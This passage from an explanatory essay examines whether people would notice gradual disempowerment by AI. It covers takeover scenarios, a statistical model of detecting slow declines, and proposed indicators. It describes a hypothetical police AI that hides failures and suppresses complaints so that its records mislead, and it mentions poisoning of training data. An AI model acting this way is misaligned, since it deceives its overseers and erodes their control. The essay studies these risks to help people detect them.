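Suppose a weather app sends its users' locations to an advertising network, a delivery company and a government agency. A researcher would have to decide whether these are three networks that share an app or one network with three owners. If she found 20 services that might belong to the same system, she could draw its boundary in just over a million ways (2²⁰). Schneider concludes that both specialists and ordinary users would struggle to identify the boundary. She adds that a user who cannot tell how far a system extends will also have trouble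 judging whether its information is reliable.

The difficulty of saying which system has a goal does little to hide the system's effects. If regulators banned autoplaying videos and viewing time soon recovered, they would see the recovery in the viewing figures without knowing which services had caused it. Traders likewise saw the flash crash within minutes, but regulators took almost five months to explain it.

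### The boiling frog

Schneider fears that people will come to depend on chatbots for advice, company and intellectual work so gradually that they will not be alarmed. She compares them to a frog that would try to escape if dropped into scalding water, but that does not notice tepid water slowly heating up, and dies. She notes in a footnote that a real frog apparently jumps out.

She offers the frog only as a metaphor, so the footnote doesn't refute her argument, but the argument does need another reason to think people would fail to notice, especially since people, unlike frogs, can keep records. Another of her footnotes suggests one, which is that younger people will not remember a time before smartphones and social media, and today's children may grow up with chatbots that help them with homework and relationships. If a change takes sixty years at a steady pace, someone who remembers only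 the last twenty has seen a third of it.

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a gradual takeover in which people don't quite realise that they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on AI. By then it may be difficult or impossible to regain control. Whittlestone and Clarke assume that AI will become good enough for people to want it to do most of the work in the economy, and that people will not understand it well enough to be sure it does what its operators want.

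Like Christiano, they describe a police force whose AI improves the figures without making people safer. In their example, it drives down complaints and hides information about failures. This is more serious than forgetting, because the records would be wrong too, and a resident who looked up thirty years of complaints would find a reassuring decline.

### Prosperity without influence

People could also keep getting richer while controlling less and less of the economy, a future that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100, and twenty years later they direct 120 in an economy of 400. They can buy a third more, but their share has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent. Newspapers that reported only growth and living standards would describe this as a success.

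Wages could mislead people in the same way. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over a growing fraction of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who waited for wages to fall before worrying would miss the early part of the change.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a 2026 paper about replacing workers with AI, describes how savings can hide a loss of skill. A firm that stops hiring junior engineers saves their wages at once. Its accounts show only this saving until the damage appears years later, when the senior engineers leave and nobody can check or repair what the software produces.

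People might miss the point at which they can no longer reverse a change, because formal authority could persist after real influence has gone, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The loss counts as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence. For example, a minister could still have the legal power to switch off the software that runs her department, even though no staff remained who could do its work.

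People can test on a small scale whether they have come to depend on software. For example, a hospital that suspects its staff could no longer manage without scheduling software can switch it off for a day, with a backup ready, and see what happens. A chart of how much work the software does would not show this dependence.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička thinks accounts like these treat people as onlookers. In the scenarios he criticises, each harm makes the others worse and nothing counteracts them. He calls this missing counteraction negative feedback, and argues that societies have usually supplied it by interpreting what was happening to them and organising against it.

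People act on their beliefs about their situation, even when those beliefs are false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička argues that workers' reaction to redundancies will likewise depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public thinks it did.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička suggests that recent hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and strikes over AI in the creative industries may be precursors of something similar. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects people who depend on AI companies for their living to organise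 in the companies' defence.

He also suggests that a forecast of very powerful AI could prevent itself from coming true, because if enough people believed it, their response might redirect or stop development before anyone built such a system. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity", and it could happen without any technical breakthrough.

This is a good objection to scenarios in which nobody reacts, but it is weaker evidence that people would understand what they were reacting to. The Luddites could see the looms and knew who owned them. People who have lost influence through thousands of small decisions might have no obvious target, and Jedlička's point about redundancies implies that they could mobilise against the wrong cause. He also accepts that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. State suppression of that unrest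 could strengthen the existing order for decades.

He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ. This helps his case, since people in a country that delegated quickly could compare themselves with people in one that did not. If the change happened worldwide at a uniform pace, they could compare it only with the past.

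### Noticing without acting together

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". Their reasons mostly concern coordination rather than noticing. Companies can use their growing wealth to change both the law and public opinion. A government with advanced AI might also predict protests and prevent them. They use this last point to answer the example of the Luddites, but it applies only once such a government exists.

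Some remedies could also weaken people in other ways. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on the state, which would no longer need their taxes. Voters might clearly see the loss of income and create this one-sided dependence by fixing it.

Jedlička lists hunger strikes and sabotage attempts that aimed to halt the development of the most advanced AI. These suggest that some people have noticed how capable it is becoming, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would notice a change in what companies and governments pursue. A manager may know that every new model writes better code without knowing how many of her firm's decisions now follow a model's advice. Whittlestone and Clarke recommended monitoring both kinds of change. Benchmarks and spending on computing power can give early warning of new abilities,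 but testing a system before release cannot show whether it will harm society while working as its makers intended.

The delay in tracing the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents shows that even the first kind of monitoring can fail when records exist but nobody connects them.

### How long a slow drift stays hidden

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It suggests detecting these losses with methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies.

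Suppose an office publishes one figure a year, the percentage of some kind of decision that people still make for themselves. The true figure falls by *d* points a year. Each reading has an independent random error with a typical size, or standard deviation, of *s* points. After *T* years the office fits a straight line to the readings. The uncertainty in the line's slope, called its standard error, is about:

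*SE* ≈ *s* √(12 / *T*³)

The uncertainty shrinks quickly because each year adds another reading and also gives the fall more time to build up. A common rule accepts a trend once it is twice its standard error. Setting *d* equal to 2 × *SE* and solving for *T* gives:

*T* ≈ (48*s*² / *d*²)^(1/3)

If the typical error is 3 points, the results are:

| True fall per year | Years until the trend shows | Total fall by then |
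|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 19 | 4.8 points |
| 1 point | 7.6 | 7.6 points |
| 4 points | 3 | 12 points |

A slower fall takes longer to detect, but people have lost less influence by the time they detect it. If they could no longer recover their influence after a fall of 10 points, the office would detect the two slower falls in time but the fastest one too late. Slowness alone therefore doesn't hide a change from anyone who measures the right quantity.

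In about half of cases, random errors would hide the trend for longer than the time shown. Errors that persist, as when a recession distorts the figures for several years, could also lengthen the delay. If half of each error carried over into the next year, a fall of one point a year would take roughly 11 years to show. An office that watched 100 unrelated figures would see about five apparent trends by chance, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

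The calculation also assumes that the office keeps the same definition for up to two decades and that nobody can manipulate the readings. The police force's complaints fail the second condition, because they would measure how well the AI discouraged complaints, no matter how many years of them the office collected.

### What to measure

One possible sign of such a transition is a fall in labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. That historical baseline does not show where the share stands in 2026, however. The share could also fall while company owners kept full control of their companies, or hold steady while highly paid managers approved whatever their software recommended.

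Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose tracking AI's own share of the economy, how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI as a fraction of the total, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely read or watched material that people create, and for government, the complexity of laws, because people can't easily challenge a law they can't follow.

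More delegation isn't always a loss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but who still get where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered only if she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values.

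They used software that protected users' privacy to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that risked doing this to users. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

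Moderate or severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers also assessed each conversation on its own, and usually could not see what people did afterwards.

It found that users rated these conversations more favorably than average. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would see nothing wrong, and might train its next model to do more of the same. The users who regretted their messages noticed only after sending them. Asking people months later whether they stand by what they did would probably reveal more than a rating at the end of a chat.

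All these figures measure how much influence people have, not whether a system is working to reduce it. Labour's share could fall simply because machines became cheaper. To find out whether anything was keeping it down, a government would have to raise it, for example by taxing automation, and see whether companies brought it down again in some other way.
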